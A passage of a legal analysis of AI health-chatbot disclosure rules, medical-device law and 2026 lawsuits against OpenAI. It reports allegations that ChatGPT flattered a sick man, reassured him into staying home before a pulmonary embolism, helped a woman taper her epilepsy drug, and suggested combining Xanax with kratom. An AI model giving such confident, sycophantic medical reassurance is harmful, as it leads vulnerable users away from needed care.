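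The more common mistake that Ellis and colleagues found among patients was thinking that a person was supervising the conversation, and none of these notices has to correct it. California's instructions for reaching a human come closest, because they suggest that no human is there yet.

### Bans on posing as a professional

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, restricts what a tool may imply about its qualifications. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against OpenAI, quotes the law's main provisions. The law extends existing bans on using the titles of licensed health professions to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses those titles in its advertising or "functionality", which includes the chatbot's own replies. It also bans wording that implies a licensed human is providing the care or advice.

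A chatbot that introduces itself as "Dr Lee" would clearly break a ban on professional titles. The "AI nurse" in Landrum and colleagues' experiment would be a harder case, because the name includes a professional title but also shows that the nurse is a machine. The experiment gives some support for such a ban, since people who were sceptical of medicine thought the AI nurse more competent. It is much less clear whether a chatbot breaks the law merely by sounding like a doctor.

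Illinois's August 2025 law on AI therapy restricts the service itself as well as how it is described, so a company can't sell AI therapy legally just by adding "I am not a therapist". Nobody may offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but may not let it communicate with clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions on its own. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

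However, the law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. A company could call much the same conversation "wellness support" and argue that the law doesn't apply. Regulators would then have to decide how much weight to give that description, a problem that also arises with medical devices.

### Why makers write "not for diagnosis"

In both the US and the EU, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to be used for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The same program may therefore be a device or not, depending on its intended purpose.

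The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule in *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012). BioSemi sold a system that recorded electrical activity in the brain, and a competitor wanted to stop it from selling the system without medical certification. BioSemi had said the system was not for medical use. The court held that equipment for investigating how the body works is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose.

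That ruling does not let companies avoid the law just by printing a disclaimer. The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a product's intended purpose by its label, instructions, promotional material and the maker's clinical evaluation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks at a company's "objective intent", and can use advertisements, statements by company representatives and the product's design as evidence. A "not for diagnosis" disclaimer is evidence of what a company intends, but an advertisement can be evidence of a different intent.

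A program that reads kidney test results is almost certainly a medical device if the company selling it advertises that it will tell you whether your kidneys are failing. If the company instead presents it as a way to learn what "creatinine" means, the program is close to a medical dictionary. The slogan "Understand your test results" could describe either use, so it appeals to companies that want to attract customers without going through a medical-device review.

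OpenAI and Microsoft both say their health tools are not for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI describes ChatGPT Health as a place to ask "health and wellness questions" and connect health data, according to Gizmodo. Microsoft's Copilot Health could meet the definition of a medical device despite its disclaimer, because a regulator could cite the company's invitation to discuss symptoms as evidence of a medical purpose.

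OpenAI's usage policies are even harder to reconcile with its health product. In October 2025 the company revised them to prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Tech Justice Law interprets this as forbidding people to use ChatGPT on their own for personalised medical advice. Less than three months later, OpenAI invited people to connect their medical records. It could reasonably reply that explaining a cholesterol result or preparing questions for a doctor doesn't require a licence. But people connect their records to get answers about themselves, and they can't be expected to know where explanation ends and licensed advice begins.

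Under US law, some products fall between these extremes. Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. It also excluded some software that advises clinicians, but not software that gives similar advice to patients. Even so, the FDA says in guidance that it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for symptom checkers that use a checklist to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a provider. A chatbot that discusses someone's records over several months does considerably more than these symptom checkers.

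Makers also have a reason to withhold performance statements, because these can be evidence of a tool's intended purpose. If OpenAI told the man, "In tests, this chatbot recognised 90% of heart attacks," he would learn something useful, but the FDA would have evidence that the chatbot is for detecting heart attacks. "AI can make mistakes" carries no such risk. A rule meant to keep untested medical claims off the market can therefore discourage a company from publishing its test results.

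### What medical devices have to disclose

Once a health app is a medical device, regulators can set requirements for its testing and labelling. In 2018 the FDA authorised Apple's electrocardiogram app, which uses a sensor in the Apple Watch to look for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The FDA's rule for over-the-counter apps of this type requires the maker to show, through user testing, that people can use the app correctly after reading only its labelling, interpret the result and understand when to seek medical care. The labelling must also summarise the clinical testing and describe situations in which the app may perform less well.

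Apple tells users that the app can't detect a heart attack, and that anyone with chest pain, pressure or tightness should call emergency services. If the man with the tight chest used this app, he would be told both. The FDA's rule doesn't require either statement from the chatbot, which may have just told him that he has heartburn.

The rules for most devices are less specific. US law requires adequate directions for use and warnings, in terms "likely to be read and understood by the ordinary individual". EU law requires instructions that the intended user can readily understand, covering the device's purpose, performance and remaining risks. For devices meant for laypeople, the maker must also reduce, as far as possible, the risk that users misinterpret the results.

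In 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published joint, non-binding principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. They recommend telling the relevant audience about known biases, ways the device fails, and groups of patients missing from the training or test data. They also advise choosing the timing and format to suit the user, including showing warnings on the screen when they matter. The experiments on limitation statements support a similar approach.

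The AI Act will add binding duties for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and emergency triage systems. Providers will have to supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy, limitations and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

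Even then, patients at home may gain less than they expect. The instructions are for "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital would be entitled to an account of where the system fails, but the man with the tight chest would not. If his tool is a medical device, the device rules would still protect him.

Ordinary advertising law covers products whether or not they are medical devices. In 2015 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against the marketers of MelApp and Mole Detective, two apps that claimed to assess melanoma risk from photographs of moles, alleging that they lacked adequate evidence. The settlements barred the companies that settled from claiming to detect melanoma unless they had reliable scientific support, a remedy similar to the one in the Pieces settlement over error rates. Such cases can stop a company from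 making false claims about performance, but they don't require it to disclose how well its product performs.

### Rules about saying and rules about understanding

Few of these rules require anyone to find out whether the public understood the statement.

| Rule | What people must be told | What the rule requires about understanding |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | AI generated the message, and how to reach a person | Prominent placement and clear instructions |
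| Utah HB 452 | The chatbot is AI, not a human | A clear and conspicuous notice; the optional defence also requires steps to ensure understanding |
| AI Act, Article 50 | They are interacting with AI | Clear and distinguishable information |
| Illinois AI therapy law | AI will assist with a recorded or transcribed session, and for what purpose | Explicit, informed consent; accepting general terms of use doesn't count |
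| US device labelling | Directions and warnings | Wording that ordinary people are likely to read and understand |
| EU device rules | Purpose, performance and remaining risks | Wording that the intended user readily understands |
| FDA rule for heart-rhythm apps | Test results, limits and how to interpret the output | Tests showing that users interpret the result and know when to seek care |

A company can meet the requirement in the first row by checking where a sentence appears. To meet the one in the last row, it has to recruit people and observe what they do with the product, and it can fail that test. Manson and O'Neill argue that informing someone requires that the person be able to use the information, and in one narrow area this is already a legal standard. The FDA could apply it there because the app had one purpose and a few possible results. A general chatbot has many of both,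 so its maker would have to test the riskiest uses separately.

### Winters v. OpenAI

Three lawsuits filed in 2026 concern whether a company can give people medical answers and rely on a general notice to warn them. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July. According to Tech Justice Law, which represents him, he began using ChatGPT in June 2024, when it ran on the GPT-4o model. He had spent two years seeing doctors who, he says, largely dismissed his symptoms.

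When he asked ChatGPT about a numb thigh in October 2024, it told him that it was important to consult a healthcare provider. By February 2025, it was interpreting his prostate test and offering to help with a treatment plan, without repeating that advice. The complaint alleges that such referrals became rarer as the conversations grew longer, and eventually disappeared.

In June 2025 he became so dizzy during a sermon that he had to stop. Emergency staff found him stable. ChatGPT allegedly diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to recover in his recliner. It also suggested that his condition would not count as serious until he had eight to ten more episodes. It called his choice "incredibly brave" when he wrote that people at church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital.

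On 13 July Winters suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, with blood clots in both lungs. Hours earlier, the complaint says, ChatGPT had told him that tenderness in his groin was probably not dangerous. His doctors attributed the clots to lack of movement and thought that smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms. One doctor wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI's only warning on the product was a small label saying that ChatGPT could make mistakes and that users should check important information. The label didn't say that asking the same chatbot again was a poor way to check. Winters tried to check this way between January and July, repeatedly asking ChatGPT whether it was certain that he didn't need medical help.

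OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* reports a similar response, that ChatGPT is not a doctor. These statements describe what ChatGPT is and what it is for, but they don't address the allegation that it told a sick man to stay at home.

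The complaint is one side's selection from more than a year of conversations. It also shows that Winters had better advice from relatives and church members, who urged him to get care. A jury could conclude that he ignored them by choice, or that ChatGPT persuaded him to. The emergency staff's visit also complicates the question of cause, because they examined him in person and didn't send him to hospital.

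If the referrals did fade, tests of how often chatbots refer people to a doctor may be too reassuring. Flathers and colleagues found referrals in 95% of answers to patients, but they judged replies to self-contained cases. A model could pass that test and still stop referring someone after six months of daily conversation. An audit would need to follow long conversations to detect this.

The claim based on AB 489 looks like one of the complaint's weaker ones. The law took effect in January 2026, almost six months after the embolism, and it bans implying that a licensed *human* is giving the advice. Winters knew that he was using ChatGPT, but his lawyers argue that its confident assessments implied a professional's authority. They also rely on California's much older ban on practising medicine without a licence. That ban was already in force, but applying it here raises the question of whether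 software, or the company behind it, can practise medicine.

The complaint cites a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study of ChatGPT Health, the later product. Researchers gave it 60 written cases, each under 16 sets of conditions, for 960 answers. According to the complaint, it failed to recognise the urgency of more than half of the emergencies. That is a serious finding, but it concerns the newer product and can't show what GPT-4o did to Winters in 2025.

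Winters wants damages and an order requiring OpenAI to make its models refuse requests for diagnosis or treatment. He also asks the court to pause ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe.

### The Wan and Nelson cases

Bowen Wan's parents sued OpenAI in California on 27 October. Wan, who lived in Seattle, had severe epilepsy and took 400 mg of lamotrigine a day to prevent seizures. She had lost her job, was lonely, and sent ChatGPT an average of more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). The chatbot helped her reduce the drug towards zero and reassured her about warning signs. Doctors told the newspaper that this was unsafe and could trigger seizures. Wan died in early 2026 of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

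Her parents allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it designed the schedule for reducing her dose, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegation that the reduction contributed to her death. A dosing schedule is harder to present as general information than most chatbot answers, because it tells one person how much of a drug to take and when.

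In May, the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, had brought a similar case. They allege that ChatGPT "actively recommended" combining Xanax, a sedative, with kratom, a plant-based drug, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that he had complained of nausea from kratom and that the chatbot allegedly suggested a dose of Xanax unprompted. According to the complaint, ChatGPT never warned him that the combination would probably kill him.

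OpenAI told Gizmodo that ChatGPT's current safeguards are designed to handle harmful requests safely and guide people to real-world help, and that the company keeps improving them with clinicians. That describes ChatGPT in 2026, but Nelson used it in 2025. His case also casts doubt on The Next Web's report that Winters's was the first of its kind, unless advice about mixing drugs doesn't count as medical advice.

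### How far a disclaimer can protect a company

A disclaimer might help OpenAI by serving as a warning. In California, a manufacturer has to warn consumers of dangers it knew or could have known about, unless they are obvious. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is a general warning about errors, but Winters's lawyers say an adequate warning would have restricted medical use, disclosed that the medical advice could be inaccurate, explained the risk of following it, and told people not to substitute it for professional care.

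In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), California's Supreme Court held that overpromoting a drug can weaken or cancel an otherwise adequate warning. A woman had died of a blood disorder after taking the antibiotic Chloromycetin. The manufacturer had printed warnings about the danger but had also promoted the drug vigorously to doctors. Winters could argue that ChatGPT's reassurances similarly undermined the label beneath them. The comparison isn't exact, because Parke-Davis's salespeople were promoting a drug, whereas the model was generating replies to one man.

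Winters also has to show that the missing warning was a substantial factor in his injury. Either side could cite the experiments on disclaimers. Spearing and colleagues found that a line about mistakes didn't significantly change what people believed, which supports the argument that OpenAI's label was inadequate. But neither did their longer explanation of why AI misleads, so OpenAI could argue that the general warnings his lawyers propose wouldn't have sent him to hospital. A warning tied to his situation would be easier to defend, such as "Sitting still for weeks can cause blood clots. Get medical help now if you have chest pain or trouble breathing."

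A disclaimer can also be part of a contract. The terms of use in force while Winters was consulting ChatGPT told users not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice and made them bear the risk of using it. The terms also capped OpenAI's liability at $100 or the fees paid over the previous year, whichever was more. California courts don't always enforce such terms. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital required patients to give up the right to sue for negligence before it would admit them. The state's Supreme Court refused to enforce the waiver because patients needed the service and had no power to bargain.

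OpenAI could answer that a chatbot is not a hospital and that nobody has to use ChatGPT. Most users do have a choice, but people who turn to AI because they can't afford a doctor have less of one. Courts may also treat ChatGPT as a service rather than a product, which would undermine the product-liability claims. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such claims against the companion chatbot Character.AI proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

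The disclaimer "I am not a doctor" most helps a company accused of implying that a licensed person is giving the advice, because it contradicts that implication. It helps less against a claim of unlicensed practice, which depends on what the company did as well as how it described itself. According to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, lawyers will probably argue that telling someone to stay home instead of going to the emergency room, or suggesting a change of medication, resembles a physician's judgement. An unlicensed person who wrote a schedule for stopping an epilepsy drug could hardly defeat such a claim by adding that they weren't a doctor.

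*AI in Health Care*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, advises companies to review how they disclose limits and how they escalate emergencies before such claims become settled law. Escalation may matter more in court. If ChatGPT had told Winters to call an ambulance when he was too dizzy to walk to the bathroom, OpenAI would have a much better defence than the label gives it.
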